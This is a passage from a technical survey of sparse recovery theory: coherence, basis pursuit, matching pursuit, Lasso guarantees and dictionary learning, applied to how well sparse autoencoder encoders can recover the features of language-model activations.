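| Cosine c | Variance of each strength | Variance of the sum | Variance of the difference | Chance of naming the wrong feature |
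|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ² | 2σ² | 2σ² | below 10⁻¹² |
| 0.9 | 5.3σ² | 1.05σ² | 20σ² | 1.3% |
| 0.99 | 50σ² | 1.01σ² | 200σ² | 24% |
| 0.999 | 500σ² | 1.00σ² | 2,000σ² | 41% |

As the directions of two features approach each other, the noise in each feature's estimated strength grows without limit, but the noise in the sum of the two falls. At a cosine of 0.99, we can measure the pair's total strength accurately but still pick the wrong feature one time in four. No unbiased decoder can do better if the noise is Gaussian, so a better algorithm won't help without more information about the strengths.

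The pair is easy to detect only if its members don't cancel. If their directions have a cosine near 1, strengths of 1 and −1 add to zero and leave almost nothing in h. For directions with a cosine near −1, the sum and the difference swap roles, so two equal positive strengths cancel.

### Random supports and signs

Tropp, in *On the Conditioning of Random Subdictionaries*, showed how much we gain by assuming that chance picks the active features. Take a tight frame of at least 2d directions and draw k of them at random. On average, the eigenvalues of their Gram matrix differ from 1 by at most

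Cμ√(k log(k + 1)),

provided this is below 1. If μ is about 1/√d, most sets of up to a constant times d/log d directions are therefore well conditioned, whereas coherence alone covers only about √d. The proof gives a C of about 12, and with that constant the new bound covers larger sets than the old one only above about a million dimensions.

A well-conditioned active set doesn't guarantee that a decoder finds it. Random signs supply the rest of the argument for basis pursuit:

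1. Project an inactive direction onto the span of the active ones, with coefficients cᵢ. The simpler version of Fuchs's test requires Σ cᵢ sign(xᵢ) to be below 1 in absolute value.
2. If the signs are independent coin tosses, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of failure to 2 exp(−1/(2Σ cᵢ²)).
3. This depends on the sum of squares, which can be small even when Σ |cᵢ| exceeds 1 and the exact recovery condition fails.
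4. Adding the probabilities for all inactive directions bounds the chance that any of them fails.

With 40 active features among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, Σ cᵢ² is about 0.055 for a typical inactive direction. The chance that random signs make that direction fail is at most about 1 in 4,400. Summed over all 4,056 inactive directions, this bound is about 0.92, which is too weak to show that they usually all pass, although they do in most draws.

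Candès and Plan (2008) extend this approach to the Lasso with noise in *Near-ideal model selection by ℓ1 minimization*. They assume that the set of active features is chosen uniformly at random, that the signs are random, and that the coherence is below a constant divided by log n. They also assume at most a constant times n/(‖W‖² log n) active features, where ‖W‖² is the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW. With λ = 2σ√(2 log n), the Lasso finds exactly the right features and signs with high probability if every active feature's strength exceeds 8σ√(2 log n). For 4,096 features, this minimum is about 33σ, slightly more than the typical length of the whole noise vector in 768 dimensions.

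The constants are again too strict for direct use. *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2012) restates the conditioning result with explicit numbers, requiring coherence below 1/(240 log n). For 4,096 features that limit is 0.0005, which is impossible to meet in 768 dimensions, where the lowest possible coherence is 0.033. The paper uses the result to analyse orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), so random supports help greedy methods as well as convex ones. Vompa also proves a typical-case guarantee for one-pass decoding.

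The Lasso can fail to recover a sparse code even when coherence is low. Candès and Plan combine spikes and sine waves into a dictionary of 511 directions in 256 dimensions, with a coherence of 0.09. One activation has a code with 24 active features in this dictionary, but the Lasso returns a code with 256. Such failures are unlikely when the set of active features and the signs of their strengths are random, but neither assumption fits language models well. Related features tend to be active in the same text, and strengths that are never negative don't have random signs. Positive strengths didn't prevent recovery when the directions were random, but we can't assume the same in a theorem about a fixed dictionary.

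Activating features at random doesn't prevent the Lasso from failing on near-duplicates either. Candès and Plan take two directions with cosine 1 − ε and give them strengths 1/ε and −1/ε, in units of σ. At ε = 0.01, the strengths are 100 and −100 and the activation has length 14, but its inner product with each direction is 1 in absolute value. The Lasso returns an empty code whenever no inner product exceeds λ in absolute value, so with λ above 4 it usually misses both features. Candès and Plan then build a dictionary from n/2 separate pairs of this kind and activate about 2√n features at random. For large n, the probability that at least one pair cancels is about 63%. This dictionary has no more directions than dimensions, so the failure comes from overlap alone.

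### Where basis pursuit starts to succeed

For random directions, the limit on k is known much more precisely. Donoho and Tanner showed that basis pursuit has a phase transition. In high dimensions, as k increases past a certain value, it changes abruptly from recovering almost every code to recovering almost none. A later formula by Amelunxen, Lotz, McCoy and Tropp puts the transition where d equals the smallest value, over all τ ≥ 0, of

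k(1 + τ²) + (n − k) E[(|g| − τ)₊²],

where g is a standard normal variable and₊ replaces negative values with zero. For 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, this gives k ≈ 180, compared with about three for the coherence certificate.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues located the transition experimentally by giving a Lasso solver the true dictionary and testing it on 50, 100 and 200 features with 3, 5 or 10 active. Recovery became nearly perfect once the number of dimensions d passed about 2k ln(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the number active. This rule is more cautious than the formula. With 10 of 100 features active, it requires 46 dimensions, while the formula requires 33. In 768 dimensions, the rule allows about 105 active features out of 4,096. Part of the gap probably comes from the small sizes in the experiment, since the transition is gradual when d is small.

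The curve applies to convex recovery. Without noise, the success of basis pursuit doesn't depend on the size of the strengths, so a single curve covers every distribution of strengths. OMP has no single curve because its success depends on the strengths.

The formula assumes random directions, which almost never include near-duplicates, but adding some does little harm to basis pursuit. Suppose 40 features are active at strength 1 in 768 dimensions, and feature 1 has an inactive near-duplicate w′ = 0.99w₁ + 0.14u, where u is a random direction perpendicular to w₁. Fuchs's condition then also requires ⟨v, w′⟩ < 1, which holds when ⟨v, u⟩ is below 0.07. If the shortest v violates this inequality, we can add a small correction along u. Even if all 40 active features have such near-duplicates, the corrections lengthen v by only about 1%, so basis pursuit still recovers the code in most draws.

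OMP can more easily pick the wrong feature. In the same example, the twin matches h better than w₁ does in about 38% of draws, because interference from the other 39 features outweighs the small difference between the two directions.

With noise, convex recovery loses much of this advantage. Suppose only feature 1 is active and the Lasso uses Candès and Plan's penalty for 4,096 features, about 8.2σ. Noise then causes the Lasso to wrongly activate a second feature in 28% of cases if its cosine with feature 1 is 0.99, and in 3% if the cosine is 0.9.

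### Non-negative strengths

If strengths cannot be negative, basis pursuit needs only a one-sided version of Fuchs's condition. Some vector v must have an inner product of 1 with every active direction and less than 1 with every inactive direction, with no lower limit. The earlier proof still works because it uses the lower limit of −1 only for negative strengths.

Opposite directions are then no longer a problem in themselves. If w₂ = −w₁ and only feature 1 is active, v = w₁ meets the one-sided condition. It fails the original condition, which requires the inner product of v with w₂ to be above −1, because here it is exactly −1. The two features still cancel if both are active. For random directions, ruling out negative strengths replaces |g| with g in the formula for the phase transition, which raises the limit for 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions from about 180 active features to about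 240.

For some dictionaries, we can recover the code without minimising anything. Suppose every feature direction has the same positive component a along some unit vector v. Then ⟨v, h⟩ equals a times the sum of the strengths, so all codes for h have the same sum. Non-negative basis pursuit picks the non-negative code with the smallest sum, so if x is its only answer, x is the only non-negative code for h, sparse or not. Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky proved a more general theorem of this type in 2008, for dictionaries whose directions all lie strictly on one side of some hyperplane through the origin.

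Overlap helps recovery when it comes from a direction v that all the features share. If each feature has a component of 0.5 along v and is otherwise random, a typical pair has a cosine of about 0.25, and the coherence bound guarantees recovery of at most two active features. The actual limit for typical non-negative codes in 768 dimensions is about 240. Subtracting the shared component first also reduces the overlaps, which helps greedy methods. Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky gave a version of matching pursuit with its own recovery guarantee.

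Without such a half-space, non-negativity alone never makes a code unique. Some of the directions then sum to zero when given suitable positive weights, as with the three directions at 120 degrees, and adding any positive multiple of those weights to a code leaves h unchanged. When n is much larger than 2d, random directions almost never lie in a half-space, so a decoder still needs a rule that favors sparse codes or codes with small sums.

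### Rapidly decaying strengths

OMP benefits when the active features have very different strengths. Vompa cites a 2020 analysis by Wen and colleagues for codes in which each strength, in descending order, is at most a fixed fraction α of the one before. A coherence argument shows where the benefit comes from:

1. Suppose OMP has chosen t features, all of them active. Let M be the largest strength it has not yet chosen, and S the sum of all the strengths it has not yet chosen, both in absolute value.
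2. The refit leaves errors in the chosen strengths, because these absorb part of the remaining features. The errors add up to at most tμS/(1 − (t − 1)μ).
3. An inactive direction has an inner product with the residual of at most μ times the total of S and these errors. The strongest remaining feature has at least M minus μ times everything else in the residual.
4. Comparing the two shows that OMP chooses an active feature if μ(t − 1 + 2S/M) < 1.

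If all strengths are equal, the first step is the hardest and the condition becomes the familiar (2k − 1)μ < 1. If each strength is at most half the one before, S is less than 2M and the condition becomes kμ < 1, which allows nearly twice as many active features.

At the lowest possible coherence for 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, the limit rises from 15 to 30 active features. But halving the strength 29 times makes the weakest feature about 500 million times weaker than the strongest, so even slight noise would hide it. Slower decay is more useful because with α = 0.9, the guarantee still covers 28 active features, and the weakest can be about 6% as strong as the strongest.

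Decay helps less if both features in an overlapping pair are active. Once OMP has chosen the stronger feature, the refit assigns it most of what the weaker one contributes. Apart from interference, the inner product of the weaker feature's direction with the residual is then 1 − c² times that feature's strength, which is 19% when the cosine c is 0.9 and 2% when it is 0.99. OMP may therefore run out of steps before it reaches the weaker feature, or choose an inactive one instead.

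Basis pursuit gains nothing from decay when there is no noise, so decay favours greedy methods if a model's real strengths follow this pattern.

### Overlap within small groups

Strong overlap may be confined to small groups, such as a few features for related animals, with little overlap between groups. Peotta and Vandergheynst (2007), in *Matching Pursuit with Block Incoherent Dictionaries*, allow the coherence within such groups to be arbitrarily high, and show that a simple greedy algorithm can still identify the right groups. It compares whole subspaces instead of single directions:

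1. Project the residual onto the span of each group.
2. Choose the group whose projection is longest.
3. Refit the contributions of all the chosen groups, and repeat.

Let ν be the largest cosine between a vector in one group's span and a vector in another's. A group version of OMP is guaranteed to find the right groups if at most k are active and (2k − 1)ν < 1. The proof is the coherence proof for OMP, with lengths of projections in place of absolute inner products. With ν = 0.05, up to ten groups may be active, even if the directions inside each group have cosines of 0.99 with each other. Eldar and Bölcskei (2008), in *Block-Sparsity*, prove that a condition of this type guarantees recovery both by a group version of OMP and by a convex method that minimises the sum of the groups' lengths. *Conditioning of Random Block Subdictionaries with Applications to Block-Sparse Recovery and Regression*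 (2013) extends the typical-case analysis of convex recovery to groups.

The value of ν can be large even when individual features in different groups have small cosines with each other. Suppose unit vectors w₁ and w₂ are in the same group and have a cosine of 0.99, while w₃, a unit vector in another group, has cosines of 0.03 and −0.03 with them. The difference w₁ − w₂ has a length of only 0.14 and an inner product of 0.06 with w₃, so its cosine with w₃ is 0.42. This overlap alone would reduce the guarantee to a single active group.

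The guarantee covers which groups are active and what each contributes to h. Splitting a group's contribution among its members has the same noise problem as the two-direction calculation. We also have to know the groups in advance, and a chain of related features may have no natural place to divide it. If "puppy" overlaps with "dog" and "young", and "young" overlaps with "child", the groups could merge until they are too large to be useful.

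### Well-separated active features

A dictionary can contain many near-duplicates that are rarely active together. *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary* (Schnass, 2026) models this by drawing each feature independently and rejecting every set that contains a pair with a cosine above a threshold μ₀. The remaining sets, up to a size of about d/log n, are well conditioned with high probability if μ₀ is small enough and the whole dictionary is reasonably spread out. Without the rejection step, a random set of 40 active features from a dictionary of 4,096 features that form 2,048 close pairs would include both members of some pair about 17% of the time.

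The constants in this proof are also large. With 40 features active on average before rejection and eight features per dimension, we need more than 100,000 dimensions before the theorem shows that the eigenvalues are likely to stay within 0.5 of 1. The theorem also covers only the active directions. It ensures that we can estimate the strengths stably once we know the support, but a decoder that has to find the support can still select an inactive near-duplicate by mistake.

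How far near-duplicates mislead a decoder depends on the pattern of overlap. Consider again the infinite sequence in which directions j places apart have cosine βʲ, now with β = 0.9. One direction's overlaps with all the others add up to 18, far above what coherence theorems allow. Yet if an inactive direction lies a places after one active direction and b places before the next, its projection onto the active span uses only those two, and the coefficients add up to

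(βᵃ + βᵇ)/(1 + βᵃ⁺ᵇ).

This is below 1 because 1 + βᵃ⁺ᵇ − βᵃ − βᵇ equals (1 − βᵃ)(1 − βᵇ), which is positive. The exact recovery condition therefore holds for every finite support, so OMP and basis pursuit both recover every such code, even for β = 0.99.

Noise affects the estimated strengths of active features less when those features are farther apart. At β = 0.9, the noise variance for a feature in the middle of the set grows by a factor of 9.5 if neighbouring features are all active, but by a factor of 1.3 if only every tenth feature is active. This sequence has no more directions than dimensions, so it shows only that high coherence need not prevent recovery. Bernstein, Fernandez-Granda and colleagues proved that convex recovery succeeds with sufficiently separated active features in overcomplete dictionaries whose overlaps vary smoothly with some underlying quantity, such as the position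 of a heat source. The theorem would apply to a language model's features only if they had a similar smooth structure.

### Recovering h without recovering x

Some guarantees survive any amount of overlap because they don't concern the code. Candès, Eldar and colleagues (2010), in *Compressed Sensing with Coherent and Redundant Dictionaries*, consider a vector h = Wx that we observe only through a smaller number of linear measurements y = Ah plus noise. They estimate h by choosing the vector ĥ with the smallest sum of absolute values in Wᵀĥ, among those that fit the measurements. The estimate is accurate if three conditions hold:

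- W is a tight frame.
- A nearly preserves the length of every combination of a few dictionary directions, as a random A with enough rows does.
- The inner products Wᵀh are nearly sparse.

None of these limits the coherence of W, and two columns may even be identical. In that case no method can recover x, because a strength of 1 on the first column, on the second, or split between them gives the same h. In one experiment, Candès and colleagues reconstructed a radar signal of 8,192 samples from 400 measurements, using a dictionary of about 490,000 strongly overlapping directions. They recovered the signal well but not its code. The method can even recover the Dirac comb, although two different codes produce it.

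Davenport, Needell and Wakin (2012) develop a greedy counterpart in *Signal Space CoSaMP for Sparse Recovery with Redundant Dictionaries*. It relies on a similar condition on A, so both greedy and convex methods can aim to recover h instead of x. The convex method fails when Wᵀh is spread over many directions, which often happens when W combines two bases.

Interpretability researchers already have all d numbers in h, so they gain little by recovering it, and a good reconstruction is little evidence that the code is accurate. In the two-direction example, least squares reconstructs the noise-free activation with an expected squared error of 2σ² at every cosine below 1. The expected squared error of the code is 2σ²/(1 − c²), which rises from 2σ² for perpendicular directions to about 100σ² at a cosine of 0.99. Choosing the wrong feature also adds little reconstruction error. If only feature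 1 is active and a decoder uses feature 2 instead, the best strength for feature 2 still accounts for c² of the activation's squared length, or 98% at a cosine of 0.99.

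## What a one-pass sparse autoencoder encoder can recover

The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the inner products of an activation with a fixed set of vectors once, then applies a threshold. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) and the iterative methods start from similar inner products, but then subtract their current reconstruction from the activation and take inner products with the remainder. Without that correction, an encoder finds the right features only when few are active and their strengths are similar. Results from three 2026 papers put its limit at about √d active features if it must work for every code, and at about d/log n if it may fail on rare codes.

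### The encoder as the first step of a longer algorithm

ISTA, the iterative method for the Lasso, starts from x = 0, so its first residual is h. With a step size of 1 and non-negative strengths, its first update gives ReLU(Wᵀh − λ). This is a ReLU encoder with matrix Wᵀ and all biases equal to −λ. Similarly, the first step of iterative hard thresholding (IHT) keeps the k largest entries of Wᵀh, as a TopK encoder does. Makhzani and Frey derived their autoencoder from a variant of IHT that refits the strengths by least squares after each selection. They kept only the first selection and left the refit to training.

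With the three directions at 120 degrees, the later steps of non-negative OMP recover a feature that a single pass misses. For the code (3, 1, 0), ReLU(Wᵀh) misses feature 2 because feature 1 lowers the inner product of h with w₂ from 1 to −0.5. Non-negative OMP first selects feature 1, whose inner product is 2.5, and subtracts 2.5w₁. The residual has an inner product of 0.75 with w₂ and −0.75 with w₃, so OMP adds feature 2. It then refits both strengths and gets exactly 3 and 1.

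### Weak features beside strong ones

A guarantee for thresholding follows from coherence in three steps. Suppose all strengths lie between x_min and x_max in absolute value.

1. The inner product of h with an active direction is that feature's own strength plus interference from the other k − 1. Its absolute value is at least x_min − (k − 1)μx_max.
2. The inner product with an inactive direction consists entirely of interference, at most kμx_max.
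3. Every active feature therefore ranks above every inactive one if (2k − 1)μ < x_min/x_max, or equivalently

k < ½(1 + (x_min/x_max)/μ).

If all active features are equally strong, thresholding has the same limit as OMP and basis pursuit, whose guarantees don't depend on the ratio of the weakest strength to the strongest. At the lowest possible coherence for 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, thresholding is guaranteed to find up to 15 equally strong features. If the weakest is half as strong as the strongest, the number falls to 8, and at one tenth it falls to 2. Makhzani and Frey prove a slightly stricter version of the thresholding condition, kμ ≤ x_min/(2x_max).

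We can sharpen the condition by adding up the actual strengths instead of counting each as x_max. If S is their sum, thresholding succeeds when μ(2S/x_min − 1) < 1. The condition for OMP's first choice replaces x_min with x_max, because only the strongest feature has to stand out. Rapid decay in the strengths therefore helps OMP and hurts thresholding. When each strength is 0.9 times the one before, the coherence guarantee in this example covers 28 active features for OMP and 9 for thresholding.

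The dependence on the weakest feature is not an artefact of the proof. Suppose features 1 and 2 are active, and an inactive feature 3 overlaps with feature 2 more than feature 1 does. If feature 1 is weak enough, w₃ has a larger inner product with h than w₁ does, however small the overlaps are.

Recovery is harder with a ReLU encoder than with TopK because a ReLU encoder's thresholds are the same for every activation. If one text activates its features at strength 1 and another at strength 10, TopK can rank the features in each text separately. A ReLU threshold must be above the interference in the second text and below the true strengths in the first. Recovery therefore depends on the ratio of the weakest to the strongest strength across both texts, which is 1/10, even though the strengths within each text are equal.

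### Codes of zeros and ones

Ivanitskiy and colleagues remove the problem of unequal strengths by considering codes whose entries are all 0 or 1. They ask when ReLU(Wᵀh + b) has the same support as x, for the best choice of biases b. If the encoder must work for every code with at most k active features, they find the exact condition:

1. When feature i is inactive, its bias must cancel the worst possible interference. So −bᵢ must be at least the sum of the k largest positive overlaps of wᵢ with other directions.
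2. When feature i is active, up to k − 1 others may push its inner product down. So −bᵢ must be less than 1 minus the sum of the k − 1 largest negative overlaps, in absolute value.
3. A suitable bias exists exactly when the two sums add up to less than 1.

Checking this condition requires only each feature's overlaps, sorted by size, whereas nobody knows an efficient way to check the null space property. The condition also depends on the signs of the overlaps. In the simplex of six directions, where every cosine is −0.2, interference only lowers the inner products. The encoder finds the right features when up to five are active, although codes with arbitrary strengths are unique only when at most two are active.

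For most dictionaries, the encoder's limit is close to the one from cumulative coherence. Let K be the largest number for which μ₁(K − 1) < 1. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the encoder's limit lies between ⌊K/2⌋ and K. In an equiangular tight frame with more than d + 1 directions, positive and negative overlaps are common enough that the limit is exactly ⌊K/2⌋. Such a frame of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, if one exists, would have K = 31 and a limit of 15. For Gaussian dictionaries, K is between order √(d/log n) and order √d.

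Many more features can be active if chance selects them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues fix a dictionary and activate each feature independently with the same probability. They set each bias to −½ minus the average interference, so the encoder makes an error only if the interference on some feature departs from its average by at least ½. Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the probability of large departures in a sum of independent terms, then gives a guarantee for a tight frame. The encoder finds the right support with probability at least 1 − q if the expected number of active features is at most

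d · [1/(8 log(2n/q)) − μ/6].

For coherence well below 1/log n, this limit is of order d/log n, but the constants are again restrictive. With 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, the lowest possible coherence and q = 0.1, the formula allows about four active features, fewer than the worst-case limit of 15. At the same ratio of directions to dimensions, the formula's limit exceeds the worst-case limit only above roughly 6,000 dimensions.

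A normal approximation gives a more realistic estimate for random directions. With k features active at strength 1, the interference on any inactive feature has a standard deviation of about √(k/d). For 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions and a threshold of ½, an encoder makes an error on about 2% of codes with 10 active features. With 40 active features, it typically turns on nearly 60 inactive ones by mistake. A TopK encoder set to k = 40 correctly identifies about 36 of the 40, while basis pursuit usually recovers all of them.

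A better activation function can't remove this interference. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) analysed the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues in *The Persian Rug*, for a large number of equally common, independent features. Each output depends on its feature's strength plus interference that behaves like Gaussian noise. The code fully determines the interference, but it can't be subtracted using a single output alone. Cowsik and colleagues concluded that any other activation function applied to each entry, or any rule for selecting entries, can reduce the reconstruction error by at most a constant factor.

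### One linear decoder for every code

Most SAEs learn their encoder matrix separately from the dictionary, so it could in principle separate features better than Wᵀ does. Garg and colleagues therefore allow any dictionary W and any decoder matrix B. They require every entry of Bᵀh to be within ε of the true strength, for every code with at most k active features and strengths between −1 and 1. About k² log n dimensions are enough, because random directions then have overlaps below ε/k, and k of those add up to less than ε. Garg and colleagues also prove that at least

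(k²/log k) · log(n/k)

dimensions are necessary, up to a constant that depends on ε. The proof looks for a feature on which many others interfere in the same direction:

1. The entries of BᵀW show how strongly each feature affects each output. This n × n matrix has rank at most d, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1.
2. By a theorem of Alon, a matrix of low rank with ones on the diagonal has a sizeable entry somewhere off it. Applied to smaller blocks of BᵀW, this means that if d is too small, any group of about n/(4k) features contains a pair with interference above ε/k.
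3. By Turán's theorem on graphs, there must then be so many such pairs that some output suffers this much interference from at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of those interfere with the same sign. Activating these k features moves an output that should be zero by more than ε.

The same lower bound applies to 0/1 codes when the decoder also has biases and an increasing activation function, as long as k is below √n, so it covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders. The proof does not cover TopK because its cutoff depends on all the scores.

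Basis pursuit needs only about k log(n/k) dimensions for the same codes. With one million features and 100 active, that is about 920 dimensions, compared with about 20,000 for the lower bound on linear decoders. Both figures assume the hidden constants are one, so they illustrate the difference in growth but aren't estimates of how many dimensions a real model needs.

A separate encoder matrix lets a one-pass encoder read every strength accurately even when the feature directions have cosines of 0.9 with each other. Each encoder vector only has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. Garg and colleagues achieve this by adding one shared vector to all the feature directions and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to all the encoder vectors. High coherence in W alone therefore doesn't show that a one-pass encoder fails. If all the vectors must have length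 close to 1, however, the feature directions must again be nearly perpendicular.

### Why order k log n can also be enough

Vompa proves that linear decoding needs only order k log n dimensions if we fix the set of active features and then draw the directions at random:

1. The interference on one feature is a sum of at most k terms, each a strength times the overlap of two random directions. The probability that it reaches ε is at most 2 exp(−dε²/(2k)).
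2. Adding these probabilities over all n features gives a total of at most 2n exp(−dε²/(2k)).
3. Without noise, the decoder Wᵀh is therefore accurate to within ε, with probability at least 1 − q, if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/q).

For strengths of 0 or 1, a tolerance of ½ is enough to identify the features. With that tolerance and q = 0.1, the formula allows 8 active features out of 4,096 in 768 dimensions, while 40 active features need about 3,600 dimensions. Weak features require more dimensions here too. If strengths range from 0.1 to 1, the tolerance must fall to 0.05, which raises the required number a hundredfold.

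Vompa's result is compatible with the lower bound of Garg and colleagues, who require one dictionary to work for every set of active features. Vompa guarantees only that each set works in most random dictionaries, so every dictionary may fail on some sets. To cover all sets at once, we would have to sum the failure probability over about (en/k)ᵏ sets. The logarithm of that number is about k log(n/k), so the required dimension would grow by a factor of k, back to order k² log(n/k).

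The two results of Ivanitskiy and colleagues differ in the same way. To allow k active features, d must grow like k² under the √d limit and like k log n under the d/log n limit.

| Result | Codes covered | Dictionary | Dimensions, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues, worst case | every 0/1 code with k active features | equiangular tight frame | k² |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues, random supports | most 0/1 codes | any nearly tight frame with low coherence | k log n |
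| Garg and colleagues | every code with k active features | the best possible, with any linear decoder | at least (k²/log k) log(n/k) |
| Vompa | codes on one fixed support | most random draws | k log n |

The first row is consistent with the third, even though it has no factor of log n. A real equiangular tight frame has at most d(d + 1)/2 directions, so when d is of order k², log n is at most 4 log k plus a constant. The factor log(n/k)/log k in the lower bound therefore stays bounded.

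The more favourable results require the set of active features to be unrelated to how the features overlap. Vompa gives an example where this may fail. "Christmas" and "December" often occur together and may have similar directions, which helps an encoder recognise both in a typical text. In a text about Christmas in July, the same overlap would raise the score of "December" even though that feature should be inactive.

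### The amortisation gap

Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for each activation. An SAE encoder replaces those separate solutions with one fixed function, a method called amortised inference, and the resulting loss of accuracy is the amortisation gap. O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a ReLU encoder always has such a gap when n exceeds d and at least two features can be active together. This holds even for dictionaries from which compressed sensing methods recover every code. In its simplest form, the argument uses only codes with one or two features at strength 1:

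1. Let the encoder be ReLU(Bᵀh), and let P = BᵀW. Since h has only d entries, P has rank at most d.
2. When only feature i is active, its output must be 1, so Pᵢᵢ = 1.
3. When features i and j are both active, output i must still be 1, so Pᵢᵢ + Pᵢⱼ = 1 and Pᵢⱼ = 0.
4. Repeating this for every pair shows that P is the identity matrix, which has rank n. This is impossible because n is larger than d.

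Adding a bias doesn't change the result. Comparing steps 2 and 3 still gives Pᵢⱼ = 0, and bᵢ can't be positive because feature i would then turn on when only feature j is active. So Pᵢᵢ = 1 − bᵢ is at least 1, and P still has rank n.

The theorem concerns exact strengths and doesn't quantify the gap. When the directions are 120 degrees apart, the encoder ReLU(Wᵀh) turns the code (1, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 0), but a least-squares refit on those two features restores the correct strengths. The same refit works whenever the encoder finds the right support (the set of active features) and the active directions are linearly independent. It can't repair the code if the encoder selects the wrong features. For 0/1 codes, Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a condition for when an encoder of this form can find every support.

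Researchers disagree about whether an SAE should have a stronger encoder. According to O'Neill and Klindt, the main argument for a simple one is that a stronger encoder might find features the language model doesn't use. A single neuron in the next layer also computes one weighted sum and applies a nonlinearity, so it faces limits similar to the encoder's. O'Neill and Klindt reply that activations result from many rounds of computation, so such a simple encoder is too conservative. Vompa adds that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can provably implement iterative decoding across their layers. A model could therefore use features that no one-pass encoder can read, but Vompa leaves open to what extent trained models do so.

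### Encoders that iterate

Several autoencoders replace the single pass with a fixed number of updates, all trainable by gradient descent. The classical guarantees below assume that the decoder's columns are the true feature directions, which training does not ensure. Here h is the activation minus the decoder's bias.

**MP-SAE** uses matching pursuit as its encoder. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, designed it for concepts arranged in levels, such as animals and particular species, where directions on the same level may overlap but those on different levels are perpendicular. It starts with x = 0 and r = h, then repeats

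j ← the feature with the largest ⟨wⱼ, r⟩, a ← ⟨wⱼ, r⟩, xⱼ ← xⱼ + a, r ← r − awⱼ.

Because the residual never grows, users can change the number of steps after training. If the encoder selects by absolute value, as classical matching pursuit does, the exact recovery condition ensures that every selected feature is active. Mo's restricted isometry condition for OMP also ensures this, because the proof that each choice is correct needs only a residual made up of active directions. Neither condition guarantees exact recovery in k steps, since MP-SAE never refits the strengths of features it has already selected. Costa and colleagues observed that residuals were often nearly perpendicular to all the earlier choices even without this refitting. But the dictionaries that MP-SAE learned from image models had higher cumulative coherence than those of standard SAEs, so training did not bring them closer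 to meeting the classical conditions.

**IHT-SAE**, which Vompa introduced, starts from the output of a learned TopK encoder and repeats

x ← TopKReLU(x + ηWᵀ(h − Wx)),

where TopKReLU keeps the k largest entries and replaces any negative ones with zero, and training sets a separate step size η for each update. A false feature can leave the code at a later update, and the number of updates doesn't depend on k. In MP-SAE, by contrast, k steps can find k features only if each selects a new one.

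With η = 1, the IHT guarantee carries over when the true strengths are non-negative. Under Zhao and Luo's condition, δ₃ₖ < 0.618, the error shrinks from any starting code with at most k active features, including a learned one. Setting negative entries to zero only moves them closer to the true values, which are non-negative. For other step sizes, the error still shrinks if |1 − η| + ηδ₃ₖ is below 0.618. When δ₃ₖ = 0.3, this allows any η between about 0.55 and 1.24, but training may move η outside that range.

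**Learned soft thresholding**, or LISTA, turns a fixed number of ISTA steps into the layers of a network. Gregor and LeCun introduced it in 2010 to approximate sparse codes faster than ISTA does. For non-negative strengths, each layer computes

x ← ReLU(Bᵀh + Cx − θ),

with B, C and the thresholds θ learned from data. Starting from x = 0, the first layer is an ordinary ReLU encoder. The matrix C lets later layers subtract interference between features that are already in the code. If B = ηW, C = I − ηWᵀW and θ = ηλ, the network performs ISTA exactly. With a small enough η and enough layers, it approaches the Lasso solution and inherits the Lasso's guarantees. Freely trained matrices need not satisfy these equations, so they don't inherit the guarantees automatically. *From Flat to Hierarchical* cites later proofs that some unrolled versions of ISTA converge at a linear rate, meaning that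 each layer reduces the error by at least a fixed factor.

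## When the feature directions must be learned from data

Every guarantee so far assumes we know the dictionary W. For a trained language model we have only the activations, so we must estimate the feature directions and the codes together. The earlier results help only if the estimated directions are accurate.

An error in the directions acts as noise. If a method learns v₁, …, vₙ in place of w₁, …, wₙ, the activation for a code x is

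h = Σ xᵢvᵢ + Σ xᵢ(wᵢ − vᵢ),

and the second sum is noise for a decoder that uses the learned directions. A cosine of 0.95, which Plascencia counted as recovery of a direction, leaves a difference of length 0.32 between wᵢ and vᵢ. If the errors of different features are unrelated, the noise has about 10% of the squared length of the activation, however many features are active. With ten active features and the lowest possible coherence for 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, the earlier noise bound then allows an error as long as the code itself.

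On the other hand, many activations reuse the same directions, and this repetition can be enough to determine W.

### When the data determine the dictionary

The dictionary's size must be limited, because with as many directions as activations, each activation could have its own direction and every code would have one active feature. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, therefore compare W only with other dictionaries of n directions. They assume that W meets the spark condition, so that every code with at most k active features is unique, and that the data contain enough varied codes on every possible set of k features. Then any n directions that reproduce each activation using at most k active features are the columns of W, up to order, sign and scale, and the codes match in the same way.

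For k = 1, one activation along each feature direction is enough. A competing dictionary that uses one direction per activation must contain a direction parallel to each wᵢ, and it has only n places to put them. For larger k, the proof compares subspaces:

1. Take many activations with the same support S, with strengths varied enough that any k of the activations are linearly independent. Any k of them then span the same k-dimensional space as the directions in S.
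2. The competing dictionary assigns each of these activations one of its own supports. If there are k times as many activations as possible supports, at least k of them must share a support S′.
3. Those k activations lie in the span of the competing directions in S′, which has at most k dimensions. The two spans are therefore equal.
4. This holds for every S. Two supports that have only feature i in common have spans that meet only in the line along wᵢ, and a combinatorial lemma turns the matching of subspaces into a matching of single directions.

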